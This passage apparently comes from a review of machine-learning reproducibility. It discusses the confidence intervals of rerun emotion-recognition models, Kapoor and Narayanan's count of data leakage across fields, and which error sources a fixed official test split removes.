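Even with settings chosen on the test data, the tuned models have no clear lead over the combined entries from 2009. The 95 per cent interval around 0.717 runs from 0.706 to 0.728, which includes the combined entries' 0.712. On five classes, the interval runs from 0.437 to 0.472, which includes their 0.440. These intervals may be too narrow if the calculation treated the clips as independent.

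The study does not rule out progress in the field. The correlation between a model's year of publication and its score was 0.12 on two classes and 0.09 on five, but the 95 per cent intervals run from about −0.2 to 0.4. The fixed settings also put some newer models at a disadvantage, and the dataset is in German, which some of them had not been trained on. The comparison does show that a 20-point gain on another dataset need not mean much progress on this one.

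A fixed split does not control which data a model was trained on beforehand. On MSP-Podcast, the best model in the study had been trained on an earlier release of the same collection, and the researchers suspect this helped it.

### Leakage in other fields

Rerun studies cover a few dozen systems at most, whereas surveys of leakage cover far more papers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan have since extended the list on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest count, from May 2024, is 41 reviews in 30 fields, which found errors in 648 papers.

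Calculating a rate from that number also requires the number of papers the reviewers read. In the 20 of 41 reviews that give both numbers, reviewers found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. The share ranges from 15 per cent in a review of brain-imaging studies to 100 per cent in two small reviews, and one review of legal studies accounts for 156 of the 560. Reviewers tend to look where they expect problems, so the share among all papers is probably lower.

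One entry covers affective computing and lists eight affected papers, in which researchers prepared the data or selected features using the training and test data together.

Kapoor and Narayanan also mean something different by reproducibility. They count a result as irreproducible if an error in the analysis changes or challenges the finding, even if the code returns the published number every time. A result from a random split of CREMA-D is irreproducible by their standard, but reproducible and wrong by the definition used for shared tasks. They also exclude modelling contests in which an independent party provides a fixed dataset, so their count is evidence about what happens when researchers draw their own splits, not about shared tasks.

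Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study is about predicting civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple and much older method. In some of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or reused a dataset filled in that way. In others, they had used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. They note that nobody could have found these errors from the papers without the code.

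Some papers contain clues to leakage. In the rescue-gesture study with six people, Varga noticed that test accuracy stayed slightly above training accuracy throughout training, and that both passed 99 per cent. That pattern is suspicious, but it can occur without a leak when the training method deliberately makes the task harder during training than during testing. The size of the test set was better evidence of leakage in that study.

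### Which causes a fixed split removes

These studies found three main causes of disappointing reruns: leakage, random variation and missing detail. A fixed official split deals with only some of them.

| Cause | Effect of a fixed official split |
|---|---|
| Each paper tests on different speakers or clips | Removed, if the organisers also fix which clips and labels count |
| Speakers or sessions overlap | Removed, if the organisers grouped the recordings correctly; otherwise every entrant has the same leak |
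| Teams choose models by their test scores | Not removed, unless the labels stay hidden and the organisers limit submissions |
| A pretrained model has already seen the test data | Not removed |
| Seeds change the score | Not removed |
| Code, settings or weights are missing | Not removed |

An official IEMOCAP split from the start would have prevented the random splits in nine of the 18 papers. Fixing the classes as well would have made all 26 scores comparable. An official split would not have helped with the ten papers that lack working code. Researchers also have to use the split as intended. DAIC-WOZ has an official split, but most papers on it report only validation scores.

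A fixed test set makes comparisons between systems more precise because all of them are tested on the same speakers, but scores still vary between seeds. Organisers and entrants can reduce this variation only by averaging more runs. For the least stable retrieval system and an equally unstable rival, averaging ten runs of each would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 4.6 points to about 1.5, and a lead of 5 points would then be fairly strong evidence that the leading system is better.
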